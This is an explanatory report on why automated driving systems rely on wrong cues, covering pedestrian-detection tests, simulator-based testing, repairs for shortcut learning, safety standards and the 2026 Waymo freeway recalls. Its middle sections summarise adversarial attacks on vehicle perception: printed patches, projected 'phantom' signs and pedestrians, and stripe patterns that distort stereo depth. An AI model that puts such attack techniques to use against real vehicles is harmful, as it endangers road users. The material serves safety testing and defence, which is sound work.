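These collision rates depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so they don't show how often the cars would hit pedestrians on real roads. The differences between outfits are more useful for finding a cue. The results for the Mazda with dipped headlights were as follows.

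| Mannequin's clothing | Speed reduction, no street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Honda slowed for the mannequin in black or white when there was street lighting, but it never slowed for the jacket or the strips in roughly two dozen trials, about two per condition.

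Poor visibility can't easily explain these results. Adding reflective strips to black clothing makes a pedestrian brighter without changing the rest of the scene, yet both systems stopped responding. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate segments rather than one human form, but they did not test this. Glare from the strips could instead have disrupted the camera's exposure, or the systems could have learned to associate reflective strips with posts and barriers.

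The Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one trial, so a production car can do the task. But the three cars had different sensors, and two had radar as well as cameras, so the Forester's success doesn't prove that the other cars' sensors recorded enough to recognise the mannequin.

The usual safety ratings did not reveal the problem. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the mannequins in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and that the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly, and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. As with a held-out test set, a system can do well by responding to whatever the standard mannequins have in common.

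### Signs and lights in the wrong place

Drivers have also come across such scenes by accident. In 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car's software mistook a low yellow moon for an amber traffic light and kept trying to slow down. In another video from that year, a Tesla followed a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights, and the car's display showed them as a stream of signals on the road ahead.

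Both cases suggest that the software relied too much on what a traffic light looks like and too little on where it was. As the car approaches a real signal 50 m away, the signal gets larger and moves across the image, while the moon does neither. Traffic lights carried on a lorry move with the traffic. These differences are visible in a sequence of images, so missing sensor information is unlikely to explain the errors. But we can't tell from the videos whether the software couldn't use this evidence or gave it too little weight.

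A model can also rely too much on the surroundings of a sign or light, as GTRS did when it scored traffic lights partly by the vehicle in front. A change that makes a detector rely more on context could therefore fix the error with the moon but cause a new one at a junction with an unusual layout. It makes sense to test for both errors by placing familiar signals where they couldn't be real and real signals where they are unusual.

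### Collections of unusual objects

Waiting for drivers to post videos is slow, so researchers have built datasets of things that rarely appear on roads, commonly in one of three ways. Lost and Found placed small obstacles, such as lost cargo, on real roads and filmed them from a car. Fishyscapes includes ordinary street photographs with unfamiliar objects pasted into them. CODA searched existing driving datasets for unusual objects.

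Each method has a weakness. Staged scenes can include only objects that people have thought of and can safely put on a road. Pasted objects may have unnatural edges or lighting, which a model can learn to detect instead of the object. Searching old recordings gives the most natural scenes, but it finds only what the cars drove past and the search method could pick out.

These datasets also concentrate on unfamiliar objects, while the failures above involved familiar things in unfamiliar combinations. Pedestrians and reflective strips are both ordinary, but a dataset with a thousand strange objects could easily contain no pedestrian wearing strips at night. Because the datasets mostly score whether a model detects an object, they provide little evidence about whether a planner would respond to it.

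When a model misses a strange object, the most natural explanation is that it can't detect such objects, but that also needs checking. MonoDepth, for example, missed the fridge only when there was no shadow under the fridge. Adding a second image that differs in one respect makes a dataset entry much more informative.

### Scenes designed to fool the car

Security researchers instead design scenes to produce a particular error. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on cameras, lidars, lane detection and sign recognition. Some use printed patterns to hide a pedestrian or a car from a detector. In one, a dirty-looking patch of road made a lane-keeping system steer left. In another, sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h.

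The survey divides attacks according to whether they target the training data, the model or the input. Attacks on the input are the most useful for finding cues a model already uses. Tampering with the training data may plant a new cue, so it is weak evidence of what the model would have learned otherwise. One input attack places objects near a vehicle instead of on it and still degrades several camera-based detectors. Gupta and Passerone say this exposes the detectors' over-reliance on contextual cues.

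In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) exploited the opposite fault by showing driver-assistance systems images with no depth, which they call phantoms. Tesla's Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a stop sign that appeared for an eighth of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. A Mobileye system also reported phantom signs as real.

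A phantom is the reverse of a painted wall, because it makes a flat surface look like an obstacle when the road is clear. A system that brakes for a phantom may still be able to tell it from a real obstacle. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla probably had a "better safe than sorry" policy of braking for anything that looked like an obstacle, even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. That policy is reasonable for a pedestrian, because ignoring a real one could be fatal, but it is harder to defend for a sign that appears for an eighth of a second in an advertisement.

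The researchers also trained a detector to recognise phantoms from a camera alone, using an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. The images therefore contained enough information to identify most phantoms, which is evidence against the idea that the systems failed because their sensors didn't capture enough. Tesla and Mobileye have changed their systems since 2020, so the results don't describe current cars.

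### When an attack works on a model but not on a car

A pattern that fools a sign detector in a laboratory may have no effect on a car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of such attacks on commercial cars. The test used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and three published attacks, each meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks designed on one detector and tried on another.

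Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two (6.67%) hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, although that car still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack. One attack had worked on a commercial car, according to its designers, but it failed on all four cars here.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Hiding a sign from such a system for most of the approach isn't enough, because a single detection puts it in memory.

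If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. Over the same ten chances, a detector that accepts a fake sign only 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of accepting it at least once. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rate of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

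The road tests probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The cars drove at 5 mph, so an approach of 50 m took about 22 seconds. At 25 mph it would take 4.5 seconds, giving the car far fewer chances to detect the sign. Three runs per combination is also a small number, as with the painted wall. Still, the results show that someone looking for a wrong cue should test both the detector and the whole car, because a detector can depend on the wrong part of a sign in every image while the car's memory hides most of the resulting errors.

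### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some designed scenes expose a problem that has little to do with learned cues. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns, such as stripes, distort stereo cameras' distance measurements. The researchers found the same weakness in conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the self-driving car's system measured part of it as close enough to trigger a response such as braking.

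A fence can mislead stereo depth estimation because its bars look alike. Suppose a fence with bars 10 cm apart stands 20 m from two cameras, which are 0.3 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. By the stereo formula, Z = fB / d, the correct shift between the two images is 15 pixels. But the bars are only 5 pixels apart in each image, so a bar in one image also matches the neighbours of the correct bar in the other. A mismatch of one bar changes the shift to 10 or 20 pixels, which puts the fence at 30 m or 15 m.

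| Bar that the system matches | Shift (pixels) | Calculated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour on one side | 10 | 30 |
| Correct bar | 15 | 20 |
| Neighbour on the other side | 20 | 15 |

All three matches look equally good if the system compares only a small part of the fence. The information needed to determine the distance may be elsewhere in the image, such as at the end of the fence, or in the next few frames. A conventional algorithm doesn't learn from data, so its error can't be a learned shortcut.

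The Florida team designed its defences around this cause. For conventional algorithms, it changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and stop the system from choosing the wrong match. It also modified the AI models themselves, instead of only training them on more striped scenes. A developer who assumed the model had learned a wrong cue might have collected thousands of pictures of fences without resolving the ambiguity.

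### Patterns that are useful but invisible to people

Many adversarial patterns look like noise, and it is tempting to conclude that a model fooled by noise has learned nothing sensible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns often exploit features that do predict the right answer. They consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

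E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is *robust* if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, so it does not favor the ones that people can see.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it very slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

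| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new network had evidently learned something true about cats from pictures that looked like dogs.

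Goh (2019) offers a partly different explanation in *Robust Feature Leakage*, which is that the alterations also added faint traces of features people would recognise. In Goh's account, these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. That weakens the result in the second row but doesn't easily explain the one in the third, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

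Other adversarial patterns contain no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed patterns that fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on images containing the constructed patterns did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The two results are compatible, and they suggest testing a pattern on several separately trained models. A pattern that fools several of them probably exploits something in the data, while one that fools only a single model may reflect a quirk of that model.

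Even the useful patterns may have only a narrow use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on these patterns with methods that don't use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. The networks learned much less from the patterns than from robust features, and the researchers conclude that the patterns are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

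### What an adversarial failure says about normal driving

Suppose a detector reports a stop sign whenever its score is above 1.5, and calculates the score as

score = 3 × shape + texture

Shape is 1 for an octagon and 0 for anything else. Texture is a fine pattern that people don't notice, and on real roads its value stays between −0.3 and 0.3. Every real stop sign scores between 2.7 and 3.3, and everything else scores at most 0.3, so shape determines the result in every ordinary case. An attacker who prints a pattern with a texture value of −2 reduces the score of a real stop sign to 1, and the detector misses it.

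The attack proves that the detector's output depends on texture, so texture is a cue. But texture isn't the reaction feature in normal driving, because the detector would give the same answers there without it. For a different detector, texture could vary widely across real signs and decide many ordinary cases. The same attack could succeed on both detectors, so its success doesn't show whether texture is the reaction feature in normal driving.

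An engineer can test whether the texture matters in ordinary driving by measuring how much it varies across real signs, then changing it only within that range. If the detector's output doesn't change, the texture matters for security but explains little about how the detector behaves in ordinary driving. The reflective strips don't need this check because real pedestrians wear them.

### Changing one factor in a generated scene

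Real tests with mannequins are slow because every new outfit or street takes time to arrange. Learned simulators, which are world models that generate what a car's sensors would record, can produce these variations much faster. Some can start from a recorded drive.

Waymo (2026) describes a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera and lidar data. It can rerun a past drive along a different route, or change the road layout, traffic signals or behaviour of other road users. Engineers can also change the weather or time of day with a written instruction. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

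Wayve, a British self-driving company, has a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) lists separate controls for the car's speed, the country, the weather, the number and type of lanes, pedestrian crossings, and the position and size of other road users. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, and EVMagz reports that Wayve designed it to generate "what-if" versions of dangerous situations.

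These controls suit an intervention test. An engineer could take a recorded stop at a crossing, generate it at noon and at dusk, and measure how far the planned path moves. If it moves a lot, light may be a cue. The engineer would first need to check that nothing else changed. A simulator learns from recordings in which rain comes with umbrellas and night comes with less traffic, so asking for rain may also add umbrellas. Comparing the objects a detector finds in each version would catch the larger accidental changes. Generating the noon version several times would show how much the path moves by chance.

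### Blind spots that the simulator shares

A simulator that learned from the same recordings as the driving model may have the same gaps. In the roadworks example, nearly every warning sign came with cones. If an engineer asks for a sign without cones, the simulator may draw them anyway, and a model that responds only to cones will pass the test. For a pedestrian in reflective strips, the simulator might draw a well-lit figure with pale stripes, without the glare or broken outline that a real camera would record. A painted wall could be even harder to simulate, since a simulator trained only on real roads may turn the painted road into a real one as the car gets closer.

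Some designs link the simulator to the driving model. GAIA-2 can take internal signals from Wayve's own driving model as input. NVIDIA suggests that its simulator, OmniDreams, could also serve as the backbone of a driving model. Sharing parts saves computing power. But if the shared part doesn't represent reflective strips, the simulator can't draw them properly and the driving model can't respond to them, so the test would show no failure.

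Waymo's approach should reduce the overlap, because Genie 3 learned from a very large set of videos that Waymo's cars did not record. But Waymo's cars have presumably collected few lidar scans of elephants, so the simulated scan is mostly inferred from what elephants look like in video. If a car fails in that scene, an inaccurate scan may be the cause.

The most direct check of a simulator, which the self-driving lorry company Waabi recommends, is to compare how a system drives in a simulated scene and in an identical real one. The comparison has to be scene by scene. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 200 real scenes and in 10 of the 200 simulated copies. The failure rates match, but if the car fails in both versions of only one scene, the simulator reproduced one of the ten real failures and produced nine that didn't happen in the real scenes.

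According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies show that GAIA-3's simulated tests closely mirror real driving results. That is encouraging for estimating overall performance, but it doesn't show that the simulator reproduces rare failures. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. For now, a failure in a generated scene is best treated as provisional until confirmed with real sensors, and a pass is weak evidence if the scene contains something rare in the simulator's training data.

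### From a failure to a named cue

All these searches produce failures, but each failure still has to be traced to a cue. The Honda's response to reflective strips is a good example because Kidd and Spivey had already found the failure.

The engineer first repeats the failure to make sure it wasn't chance, then simplifies the scene by removing whatever isn't needed to produce it. In a simulator, an efficient method is to remove half of the elements at a time. If one element out of 16 is responsible, four rounds will find it. If the failure disappears whichever half the engineer removes, it probably depends on a combination of elements. The engineer is looking for two scenes that differ in one respect, with the car responding correctly in one and failing in the other. For the Honda, these could be a mannequin in black under street lighting, for which it slowed, and the same mannequin with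 strips, for which it did not.

"Reflective strips" is still a loose description, because strips change several things at once. They divide the body's outline, produce glare, and resemble the markings on posts and barriers. The tester can distinguish between these explanations by varying one factor at a time in the strips on the black-clothed mannequin, since each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

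| Change | If the broken outline matters | If glare upsets the camera | If the system treats strips as road furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull grey strips in the same places | Doesn't brake | Brakes | Brakes |
| Reflective strips on a post beside the mannequin, none on its clothes | Brakes | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| Reflective strips that trace the whole outline of the body | Brakes | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |

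Real results may be mixed, since two of the explanations could both be true. The engineer could help separate them by changing the brightness of the strips in small steps, because the effect of glare should change gradually with brightness, while a dull strip breaks up the outline about as much as a bright one. With access to the camera images, the engineer could also check whether the strips had washed out the pedestrian.

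A large search will turn up some failures by luck. If a planner has a 1% chance of failing in any scene for no particular reason, a search of 1,000 scenes will find about ten such failures, and an engineer who studies them closely will probably notice something they have in common. The engineer therefore needs to test any explanation of the failures on scenes outside the search, with different streets, mannequins and weather.

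Matched pairs are an efficient way to test a suspected cue. The tester runs each new scene with and without the cue and counts the pairs in which the car fails in only one version. If the cue made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that fails. The probability that six such pairs all go the predicted way would then be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

A cue's name should be no broader than the tests behind it. "The system doesn't recognise people in reflective clothing" would be too broad for the Mazda, which slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothes when there was no street lighting. A good name also lets testers predict something new. For example, road workers often wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, a combination Kidd and Spivey did not test. If the broken outline is the problem, the fabric between the strips should restore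 it and the car should brake. If glare is the problem, the car may well fail to brake for road workers too.

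## Repairing a wrong cue and deciding when the evidence is enough

After engineers trace a failure to a cue, they still have to change the model without creating a new fault, and someone then has to decide whether the car is safe to release. Engineers can change the training data, the training method, the network design or the sensors, and the costs of these changes vary widely.

| Repair | What changes | Main cost |
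|---|---|---|
| Add scenes where the cues disagree | Training data | Finding or staging the scenes |
| Hide a tempting input some of the time | Training method | A few extra training runs |
| Correct the model while it drives | Training method | A simulator and an expert driver |
| Separate ego status from the scene | Network design | Redesign and full retraining |
| Adjust for the context of each scene | Network design | Two full training runs |
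| Add lidar or radar | Sensors | Hardware on every car, new data and retraining |

Masking suspicious objects as the car drives, as CADET does, avoids retraining, but it also weakened SparseDrive's response to relevant road users.

### Scenes where the cues disagree

The obvious repair for the cones-only model is to record more signs without cones and more cones without signs. The clearest evidence for this approach comes from robotics. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm's model, π0, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object and camera position. The model learned to choose its action based on the camera position rather than its instructions. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions.

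| Training data | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success with unfamiliar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The shortcut score is a human judgement of to what extent the robot did the wrong task. The new data removed the shortcut even though each original object still appeared from only one position. A driving team might similarly weaken the link between brake lights and stopping by adding examples of cyclists, as well as pedestrians, crossing empty streets, but that is a guess from one small experiment.

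Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly one cue gives away another when two sets of data have nothing in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the sets, measured in bits. With one camera position and one object position in each set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position gives away the object position completely. With four equally common camera positions and four equally common object positions in each set, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33.

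More variety can also make a model perform worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, another model, MiniVLA, dropped to zero success. A driving team would make the same mistake if it recorded roadworks in ten more cities where every crew puts out both the sign and the cones.

Editing existing images is cheaper than staging new scenes, but some edits will accidentally alter the cue the model should learn. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such faulty edits a simplified model can tolerate in training before it fails in some combination of cues:

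limit = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the intended cue agrees with the right answer, and q is how often a shortcut left untouched by the edits does. If the edits leave no shortcut untouched, q is 0.5. When p is 99%, the limit on faulty edits is about 4% of the edits if one untouched shortcut is right 95% of the time, and 50% if there is none. The limit can be far lower when the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. In one such simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero.

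### Hiding a tempting input

If a planner copies its own speed, the developer can hide the speed in a random share of the training examples, so the planner also has to learn to use the images. The robotics paper *SLA* (2026) tests this on 50 simulated tasks by hiding the robot's own state.

| Share of examples with the state hidden | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 53.9% |
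| 75% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

Hiding the state a quarter of the time doubled the success rate, but removing it altogether erased much of that gain. The results don't follow a smooth curve, so a team would have to experiment to find how often to hide it.

The effect of hiding an input also depends on how the planner is trained. In *CarPlanner* (2025), hiding a driving planner's past positions and speed improved its closed-loop driving when it learned by imitation. Under reinforcement learning, where the planner learns from the score its own actions earn, hiding them made the driving worse because it disrupted the planner's estimates of how good each action was.

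When an input is withheld to stop a model from relying on it, the model can also switch to another input that provides a similar cue. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a simulated drone to imitate an expert pilot. Its typical error on recorded flights was only 0.02 to 0.04 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. Lee swapped the drone's inputs one at a time with those from other moments. Swapping the last command changed the next command by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image changed it by 0.01, which showed that the drone was copying its own last command. When Lee withheld that command, the drone copied its measured velocity instead.

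*DAgger*, a method in which the drone flies and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, produced the first successes, at a rate of 21%. Further training, including versions that hid inputs, did no better, and the drone still copied its last command on the expert's recordings. Lee then added a separate safety program that kept a record of obstacles and overrode dangerous commands. Success rose to 52% and crashes fell from 72% to 22%, although far more missions ran out of time. A developer can sometimes limit the damage from a shortcut without removing it. Lee trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little.

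Driving researchers are also moving towards training in closed loop. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), a planner called Diffusion Planner lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed loop when given extra information about the car's own state. *DriveMLP* uses reinforcement learning in a simulator so that its planner learns from the results of its own actions. Zhou and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning helped on their test, where the same past motion can lead to different destinations.

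Another approach is to train the model to direct its attention to regions that matter for the task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this with robot models in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. With distracting objects on the table, the training raised the model π0.5's success rate on a coffee-making task from 58% to 85%. The higher success rate is better evidence than the improved attention maps, because the training rewarded the maps directly. For driving, annotators would have to mark the relevant regions, so the method is unlikely to correct a cue that they also misjudge.

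### Separating speed from the scene

A planner needs the car's speed as an input, so a developer may prefer to control where it enters the network. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (AAAI 2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues built AdaptiveAD, a planner with two branches. One branch builds its picture of the surroundings without ego status and plans from that picture. The other plans mainly from the car's own motion. A final module combines the two plans according to the scene.

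CausalVAD takes a statistical approach, known as *backdoor adjustment*. Suppose S is a cue, Y is the driver's action and Z is the context that affects both. The effect of the cue itself is

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, Z) P(Z), summed over all contexts Z

For example, suppose pedestrians are crossing in 10% of scenes, and drivers always stop for them. In the other scenes, drivers stop 20% of the time when the car ahead has its brake lights on. The lights are on in 90% of the scenes with pedestrians and 10% of the rest. Half of all scenes with brake lights then include a pedestrian, so drivers stop in 60% of them. Adjusting for pedestrians gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. A model that learned the 60% figure would attribute to brake lights some of the stops that pedestrians caused.

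The adjustment works only if the contexts include whatever is misleading the model. No dataset lists every context, so *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped the internal signals of an existing planner, VAD, into 19 typical patterns and used these as the contexts. If VAD's signals don't distinguish wet roads from dry ones, none of the patterns will represent glare. So although the method is called causal, it may not have found the true causes.

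Both teams tested their planners on nuScenes by setting the planner's speed input to zero. The last column shows each planner's ordinary driving score in the Bench2Drive simulator.

| Planner | Path error (m) | Path error with speed set to zero (m) | Increase | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny, the baseline for CausalVAD | 0.74 | 6.94 | 9.4 times | 42.7 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 8.9 times | 49.8 |
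| VAD, the baseline for AdaptiveAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 9.1 times | 44.4 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 8.7 times | 49.5 |

The new planners are better in every column, but relative to their ordinary error, they depend on the speed input almost as much as their baselines do. Some dependence is right, because a planner given a speed of zero should plan a shorter path. When the researchers instead set the speed to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, both new planners had about a third of their baseline's error, so the designs do limit the error caused by an extreme input. These results are good evidence that the new designs improve planning, but weaker evidence that either one has removed a shortcut.

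It is also unclear which part of AdaptiveAD produced its improvements. Adding the two branches alone raised the path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, though it lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. Most of the gain in path accuracy came from other additions, and the speed tests compared only the finished planner with VAD. AdaptiveAD needed 60 passes through the data on 32 data-centre processors. CausalVAD needed the same number of passes on eight cheaper processors, but it has to start from a trained VAD. Neither planner runs much more slowly than its baseline.

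### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Removing a shortcut can make a model fail in scenes it used to handle. Alavi shows why with a model that adds up evidence. Suppose a pedestrian adds 2 points toward stopping, brake lights ahead add 3 and crossing paint adds 1.5. The brake lights and the paint usually accompany a pedestrian, so the absence of either counts against stopping. The car stops if the total is above zero. The table gives the totals for four scenes, all with a pedestrian in the road.

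| What else is in view | Original model | After removing the paint shortcut | After removing the brake-light shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and brake lights | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Brake lights only | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Paint only | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Neither | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The original model stops for a pedestrian on a marked crossing with no other traffic, but only because the paint partly offsets the effect of the missing brake lights. If a team removes the paint shortcut, the car no longer stops there. If the team removes the brake-light shortcut instead, the car stops in all four scenes, even though the paint still influences it. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never makes the worst scene worse, and a partial repair is enough once the intended cue outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so it makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut.

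Reducing a real network's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made a dataset called UrbanCars in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Each matches 95% of the time, so both mismatch in only 0.25% of the training images. Many existing repair methods reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts but increased it on the other. A retest of only the first shortcut would have made the repair look successful. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* identifies this as a general weakness of such retests, which usually check known shortcuts but not whether the model now uses the right cue.

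### Why the retest needs fresh scenes

Retesting on the scenes that revealed the problem makes any repair look better than it is. Suppose a search of 1,000 scenes finds 40 failures, ten of them due to chance. Nearly all of those ten will disappear on a second run, so a repair that does nothing will appear to fix nearly a quarter of the failures. If the developer also trained on the 40 scenes, the model may have memorised them.

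Alavi builds this into a proposed certificate, a calculated limit on a model's error rate under a given set of edits. The certificate is valid only if the team uses data that was not used to find the shortcut and has people check a sample of the edits. It does not cover shortcuts outside that set of edits.

For the roadworks model, fresh scenes would come from towns and road crews whose scenes were not used in the search or the repair. The retest should include all four combinations of sign and cones, and also ordinary scenes the old model handled well, because a repair can break a scene that used to work, as the table above shows. A team that looks at the results and repairs the model again needs another fresh set of scenes.

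### Adding lidar or radar

A new sensor helps most when the existing ones didn't record what the car needed. Lidar measures the distance to a painted wall directly, and radar can detect a vehicle through fog. Neither would help the cones-only model learn to slow down for a warning sign.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that roads suit drivers who have eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. In August 2025 he also wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety, and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

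According to Waymo's engineers, cameras read signs and colours, lidar measures shape and distance even in the dark, and radar measures speed and works in rain and fog. They say each sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others, and the overlap lets the car continue safely if one fails.

Musk's question is a good one, but if the camera system is wrong about the wall, removing the second sensor leaves the error in place. It also removes the disagreement that would give the car a reason to slow down. A camera-only system still has to settle conflicts, for example between a painted road's position in the image and the way it moves as the car approaches. Sensors are only part of the answer. Waymo's cars carry all three kinds and still drove into closed lanes in 2026.

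A fused model, which combines several sensors in one network, can also rely on the wrong sensor. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *BEVFusion* that many earlier designs used lidar points to decide where to look in the camera images, so they could detect nothing if the lidar failed. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the lidar and the cameras agree on where the road is in nearly every recording, and the model gets little training in which to use when they differ. A team can find out which sensor the model relies on by blanking each in turn, then editing one sensor's data to contradict the other's.

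Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, avoids some of this by building two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The two may still miss the same obstacles, particularly if both learned from the same roads and labels.

### What the standards and regulations ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard closest to the problem of wrong cues. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but the design falls short in some situation. Such a weakness is called a *functional insufficiency*, and the circumstances that expose it are called a *triggering condition*. If a braking system needs an unbroken human outline to recognise a pedestrian, that need is the insufficiency, and reflective strips that break up the outline are the triggering condition. Developers following the standard sort scenarios into four groups.

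| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Change the design or restrict where the car drives, then retest | Confirm that the car still copes |
| **Unknown** | Search until the remaining risk is acceptably low | No action until a search finds them |

Before Kidd and Spivey's test, the strips were presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for the systems that failed. Publishing the result made the scenario known but did not remove the hazard.

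ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for systems that use AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, how a developer specifies and checks datasets, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. The dataset specification would be a natural place to require examples of signs without cones. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

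As of late 2026, the binding rules vary by country. In the European Union, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, pass an audit and tests, and report on the system's safety in use. The regulation suggests a benchmark of one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the benchmark. United Nations rules that many countries apply cover automated lane keeping on motorways and, since 2024, driver assistance. Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government planned to start its full approval scheme only in the second half of 2027.

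In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate and require recalls. States such as California issue permits for driverless operation and can restrict them. These rules deal mainly with how the vehicle behaves and how the company manages risk, and they don't require proof of which cue a model uses.

### What happened in the freeway closures

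California used that power against Waymo in November 2026. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, three of the company's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Effective November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

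In similar incidents in May, cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, which led to a recall in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo had recorded 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and had no final fix. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

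These reports describe what the cars did but not why. The car may have used a wrong cue, the perception model may have failed to detect the closure, or the planner may have relied on a map that showed the lane as open. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives Waymo's description, in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Entering and continuing could have different causes. The car's logs could help separate these explanations by showing whether it detected the signs and cones, what its map contained and which paths it evaluated.

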